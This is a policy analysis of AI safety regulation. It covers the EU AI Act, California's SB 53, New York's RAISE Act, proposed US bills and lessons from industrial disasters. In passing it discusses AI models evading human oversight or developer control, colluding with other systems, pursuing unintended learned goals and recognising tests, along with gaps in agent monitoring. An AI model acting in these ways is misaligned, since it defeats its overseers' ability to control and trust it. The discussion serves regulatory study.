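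In each case, someone knew enough to be worried, but the people with the strongest reason to act lacked either the knowledge or the authority. The people who could have checked accepted a document instead of inspecting what it described. This happened under prescriptive rules, a safety case and two outcome-based codes, so the problem is not limited to one kind of rule.

The people who knew about the hazards also had reasons to keep quiet or wait. Underwater valves would have cost Occidental money, and Arconic would have lost sales. Coglianese and Lazer describe a firm that would rather not find a costly hazard. Both companies fit that model, except that they had already found the hazard. A duty to analyse hazards does little then, unless the firm must also show the result to someone who can stop the work.

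The table contains only failures, but the pattern is more believable because it also appears in food-plant audits, which did not begin with a famous disaster.

### What carries over to AI

None of the four disasters was an emergent failure, since engineers already knew that fuel burns and wet timber rots. The inquiries therefore can't show whether a safety case would find a goal that an AI system had learned by accident. The Nimrod safety case gives some reason for doubt, because it took nearly four years to prepare and still did not deal with the danger of fuel beside a hot pipe.

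The inquiries are more useful for the period after somebody discovers an AI failure. The developer will usually know first, as the makers of the Grenfell panels did, and may have a product to sell. It could publish only its good test results. It could also cite safety tests run before further training changed the model, much as Kingspan cited tests of an earlier version of its insulation. A regulator can guard against this by requiring developers to disclose every relevant test, including those they abandoned, and to say which version of the model each one covers.

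Companies could also come to use a control catalog the way Approved Document B was used. Suppose a law tells companies to keep their AI agents safe, and an official catalog lists 88 controls. Most companies would treat the list as the law, because it is easier to follow and easier to defend in court. The imaginary shops could then complete every item while their stock agent still bought from unapproved suppliers. A warning that the list may not be enough would help a little, but requiring each company to explain why the controls it chose should be enough for its own system would help more.

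The people who work with a system often know things its designers do not. Nimrod crews knew about the leaks, and the shops' buyers know which suppliers have caused trouble before. A safety case written entirely by the model's developer, or by a consultant, would leave that knowledge out.

Cullen had to infer the cause of the first leak because most of the equipment lay on the seabed and key witnesses had died. Investigators of an AI accident can run the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, if the company has kept its logs and a copy of the model. They may still be unable to say why training produced the behaviour. A rule requiring companies to keep the logs and model is simple and prescriptive, and it is useful whatever the cause of the accident.

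New Zealand's experience with untreated timber suggests that before removing a control, a company should look at everything it has stopped, not only the hazard that first justified it. For example, a company might require human approval of an agent's orders because an early model often got quantities wrong. If the company removes that step once a newer model gets quantities right, it may lose someone who was also catching bad suppliers, odd prices and other problems that nobody had written down.

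## How AI laws combine the kinds of rule, and how they work in practice

A company that stops having people approve its AI agent's decisions may break the law, depending on what the agent decides. The EU's AI Act will require people to oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An agent that orders stock for shops would probably not count as high-risk.

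The Act is the broadest of the four sets of rules that matter most for capable AI. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. All four rely mainly on management-based duties and add other kinds of rules.

### The main duties and their dates

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. In July 2026, legislators moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028 to comply. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

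California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. A 2026 amendment brought the act close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Duty | Kind of rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Run a risk management system for each high-risk AI system | Management-based | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Give human overseers a "stop" button or similar procedure | Prescriptive | December 2027 or August 2028 |
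| AI Act, Article 15 | Reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Outcome-based, with no figure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable general-purpose models, and assess and reduce their systemic risks | Management-based | August 2025 |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Write and follow a safety framework, and report on each model | Management-based | Voluntary |
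| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Management-based | January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Prescriptive | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Prescriptive | January 2027 |

SB 53 places most of its duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the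 control of its developer or user. The definition applies whatever caused the model's behavior, so it covers a model that evades control in pursuit of a goal nobody knew it had learned.

Each company decides how strict its framework is, so a company that publishes a weak one and follows it may well comply. If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

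New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that included a general duty. It banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped the ban.

Both state laws apply based on who the developer is, whereas the AI Act applies largely based on what a system is for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the American approach avoids some hard classification questions but may miss capable agents from smaller companies. A fixed computing threshold can also miss a dangerous model that its developer trained more efficiently.

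### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

Article 9 is the Act's clearest management-based rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must:

1. identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights;
2. estimate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse;
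3. evaluate other risks, using data collected after release; and
4. adopt measures to address the known and foreseeable risks.

Before release, the provider has to look only for risks that somebody could reasonably foresee, which leaves out many emergent failures. After release, it must consider any risks that appear in the data, but the text does not directly require it to take measures against them. A failure found in use becomes a known risk when the provider repeats the process, so a regulator could probably still demand a fix, though a reluctant company could use the wording to dispute this.

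The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider chooses them, and it can't choose a metric for a failure it hasn't thought of. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't define what level of risk is acceptable.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They argue that this leaves out harms from emergent behaviour in the real world. Article 9's narrow scope is fair to providers, who can't prevent every bad decision by a customer through design. But the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, has much lighter duties, even though it often decides which tools and permissions an agent gets. The most effective control for the imaginary stock agent was a limit on which suppliers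 the ordering system would accept, and setting it is the deployer's job.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets results to achieve, including accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the matching rules for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, which many of an agent's tasks don't have. An agent that allocates scarce housing must balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so there may be no single right decision to measure it by. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, is more promising. But the Act mostly treats it as a matter of technical faults and backup systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that changed objectives and goals pursued in unintended ways remain largely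 out of scope.

The backup plans in Article 15 and the stop button in Article 14 are general safeguards, so they could still help with those failures. They work best when stopping the system leaves things in a safe state, which may not be possible if an agent has already paid a supplier or deleted a file.

### Systems outside the high-risk category

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and companies often can't tell whether they have one. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not clearly classify nearly 40% of them. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

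Anthropic tested something close to the imaginary stock agent when it had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, supervised by a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues use the case to show how unevenly agents perform. A shop agent like this would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so Articles 9 and 15 would not require anyone to look for such failures. Ordinary law on contracts and unsafe goods would still apply after the harm.

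### How the code of practice looks beyond its own list

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

The safety chapter starts with a list. Developers must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then search more widely:

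1. They consider what else the model could do in use. Appendices to the code suggest sources of risk, such as an ability to learn after release, collude with other AI systems or evade human oversight.
2. They decide whether each risk they find is systemic. It must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU and be able to spread widely.
3. They test the model in open-ended ways, including as part of an agent with tools, to find the limits of its abilities and any "emergent properties".
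4. They keep collecting evidence after release, including incident reports and feedback from users.
5. They decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what they don't know. If the risks are not acceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

The appendices work somewhat like the guide words in a chemical hazard study. A team can ask whether its model might collude with another one even if nobody has seen this happen. The test for systemic risk then excludes many of the possible failures the team identifies. A tendency to buy from the wrong suppliers would not pass the test, and a dangerous habit that weaker models share might fail it for not being specific to advanced capabilities.

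Gardhouse and colleagues criticise much of the Act but call the code "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive", and think it well suited to finding emergent behaviour. They expect it to work better against a single harmful response than against an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies over a long task. The developer also chooses its own methods. The code lists possible safeguards but requires only those the developer can justify as appropriate, so two companies could treat the same danger very differently and both claim to comply.

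### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves the details of high-risk duties to technical standards. The EU has made product law this way since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited legislation to "essential requirements", as the European Ombudsman explains. European standards bodies write the details, largely through committee members from industry. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Under *Article 40* of the Act, regulators must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

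A company may comply without following the standard, but it then has to show for itself that it complies. Most companies will probably follow the standard, as builders followed the official fire guidance before the Grenfell Tower fire.

The recent delay shows how heavily people rely on standards. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators said that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. A company could in principle analyse its risks under Article 9 without a standard, but legislators postponed the broad duty while standards bodies finished the details. Gardhouse and colleagues expected that work to be finished by the end of 2026.

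Researchers have started to turn the duties into lists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's requirements under 11 headings and breaks each into controls and tests. For example, an assessor confirms under human oversight that a person can take control at any time, and checks under robustness whether anyone has tested the system with "extreme loads or edge cases". Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes a yes/no item on whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness test reports.

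The developers of the stock agent could truthfully answer yes to that last item after replaying thousands of old orders. But such lists do have a purpose. Buscemi and colleagues want assessors in different countries to check the same things and produce comparable results, and they describe their own list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

The presumption may therefore turn a broad duty back into a checklist, depending on what the standards require. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no pass mark. An assessor might then confirm only that the company chose a metric and reported a score. A standard that required the company to justify its choice of test cases would preserve more of the original duty, but the assessor would need enough expertise to judge the company's reasons.

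Article 82 of the Act also lets national authorities order changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule if they find that it is still dangerous. This power is close to a general duty. It can cover failures that nobody listed beforehand, although somebody has to notice the danger.

The code of practice has a weaker legal effect than a standard. Developers may use it to demonstrate compliance until standards for general-purpose models exist, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

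### Critics of checklists and their alternatives

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Act with British and European rules on online platforms, personal data and finance. It argues that compliance with the Act tends to become "a binary tick-box activity", because a regulator can verify that a company tested its system without judging how good the test was. The Act's benefit then depends on how well lawmakers predicted which processes would prevent harm.

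Lawmakers have already had to extend the Act's list of banned AI uses. The 2026 amendment added systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators took two years to add this specific harm, which was already widespread. The ban covers tools built for that purpose, and other tools that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

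Outcome-based rules can be applied without predicting what will cause a failure. Reed and colleagues describe how a scoring system used by the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for what the system does. The ruling makes it harder for organisations to blame an emergent failure on the machine, but it came after families had suffered serious, lasting damage.

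Reed and colleagues also find that outcome-based duties become less strict in practice. Once regulators publish guidance, they tend to be more lenient with companies that follow it, so an absolute duty becomes something like a duty of due diligence.

Their alternatives include technical limits on what an agent can do, more information from the companies that supply AI systems, and continuous oversight of live systems, probably with the help of supervisory AI. They also suggest that AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard is easy to explain, but an agent could match people on average and still make rare mistakes that no person would make. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research, although some of the proposals would place new duties on companies like Microsoft.

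Despite their criticism, Reed and colleagues conclude that required outcomes, guidelines and risk management are still suitable tools for regulating agents, but that compliance checklists designed to audit the past will not work.

### Safety cases and three American bills

None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to get approval for a safety case before release, as Schuett and colleagues suggested regulators might. The code of practice comes closest, because a signatory must send the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would stop being valid. But the developer doesn't have to wait for approval and can sometimes send the report up to 15 working days late.

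A safety case is an argument that an AI system is safe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four claims it could rest on: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

A claim of inability suits emergent failures best, because it doesn't depend on what the system has learned. The shops could show that their ordering system rejects every unapproved supplier. This argument is of limited use for a capable general-purpose model, because the model can do so much. Its developer would have to rely more on controls or on trustworthiness, and trustworthiness is very hard to demonstrate if the model recognises tests.

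By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, according to the publication Transformer. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Distinctive provision | Closest kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and blocking powers, but no binding federal safety standards | Case-by-case judgment of the whole risk |
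| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Close to a required safety case, if developers must argue for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | General duty |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Outcome-based, if the limit is measurable |

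The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the most direct response to emergent failures, since it applies to actions that the developer did not intend. It would not solve the problem of harms larger than the developer could pay for. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give officials much better information than written reports do. The approval rule in the MONITOR Act would depend almost entirely on whether officials could find flaws in what developers told them.

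### What developers do now

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how developers handle these risks. It draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers, each from a different team building AI agents. The developers ranked risks, then drew a diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls against both.

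Eleven of the 35 developers considered the consequences of breaking regulations when they ranked risks, and the EU's data protection law and AI Act were among the reasons for giving a risk priority. Slightly more considered how well the agent did its task (14) or whether people would use it (13). The developers paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and loss of privacy. A management-based rule that lets a company choose its own priorities may therefore lead it to analyze threats to its product well but threats to other people poorly.

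Nine developers had no established guidance and relied largely on their own judgment to identify risks. One said they had "zero resources available". Ten struggled to assess risks, often because they had no correct answers to test against or doubted that a test would resemble real use. Another 15 said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that seemed to be someone else's job. Dividing responsibility this way makes it harder for any one team to analyse the whole system.

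Most of the controls the developers described were sensible. These controls limited the agent's tools, made its actions reversible, or required a person to confirm risky steps such as deletions. But they also make agents less useful. Twelve developers mentioned a trade-off between safety and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost.

Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they too relied on AI models. One developer said adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". The same concern applies to the supervisory AI that Reed and colleagues expect regulators to need.

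Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. All the developers worked for one large company with an AI ethics board and had experience with these risks, so other companies may do worse. The interviews also record what the developers said they did, and nobody checked whether their controls worked.

### Company frameworks and early enforcement

Outside groups have reviewed how the largest developers follow their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded eight companies in December 2025. None scored above C+ overall or above D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The grades combine what companies promise with what they do, so they are only a rough guide to whether a company keeps its promises.

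In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. Prosecutors now have a reason to read the framework closely, but the law also gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

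In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that it had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

Britain's Online Safety Act, another management-based system, requires online platforms to assess the risks of illegal and harmful content. Reed and colleagues report that when the regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the first year's assessments, it found that many left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible. American inspectors found the same kinds of fault in food safety plans, and a regulator can correct them without knowing much about AI.

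Enforcement of the AI laws has barely begun. The AI Office gained the power to fine model developers four months ago. The high-risk duties and the RAISE Act have not yet taken effect. Data protection authorities have moved faster because their law was already in force. Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because its answers included personal data without a legal basis.

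### Regulators' access, staff and expertise

European regulators have strong powers on paper. Depending on the case, they can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, examine source code, and order a company to withdraw a system or model. California officials depend much more on what developers publish or report. SB 53 does require large developers to summarize the risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to the state's emergency services office. Outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about these risks.

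Few people can use this information. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technical specialists, and some of its six units promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the code's drafting recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. METR, which concentrates on a narrow set of risks from AI agents, has about 30 people.

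Pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Annual salary, US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some above 724,000 |

The company figures are approximate because they come partly from websites where employees report their own pay, and European officials may have benefits that the table leaves out. But the British figures show that a government can pay considerably more than the AI Office does. The office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs to test the largest models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

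The AI Office can partly make up for this by using outside evaluators, and it supervises only a few developers of the most capable models. With 100 safety staff, it would have about four for each signatory of the code. That might be enough to read every report carefully, but finding a failure that the developer missed would take people who can run their own experiments, and they are the hardest to hire.

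National authorities face a broader task, because they will oversee high-risk systems in schools, banks, hospitals and many other places. Germany's draft law proposed about 100 posts for its national body. With so many systems to cover, officials will probably check documents far more often than they test systems.

### Effects on harm

Nobody can yet tell whether these laws have reduced harm. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and major incidents are rare. Developers usually release the same models in many countries and states, so researchers can't simply compare places with and without a law. They could compare large developers with those below the $500 million threshold, but the two groups differ in much more than their legal duties.

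Incident counts could also be misleading. Recorded incidents may rise when a law requires companies to report them, even if AI is becoming safer. Under the AI Act, a company must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link is hard to establish for agents, because the harm may result from a combination of the model, its tools and the customer's settings. Emergent failures are therefore among the incidents most likely to go uncounted.

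The EU's delayed timetable may eventually help researchers compare systems with and without the duties, because those for stand-alone systems start eight months before those for AI in regulated products. But hiring software and medical devices fail in different ways, and eight months is too short to learn much about rare accidents. Researchers could learn more if companies and regulators started recording incidents in the same way now, before either set of duties begins.
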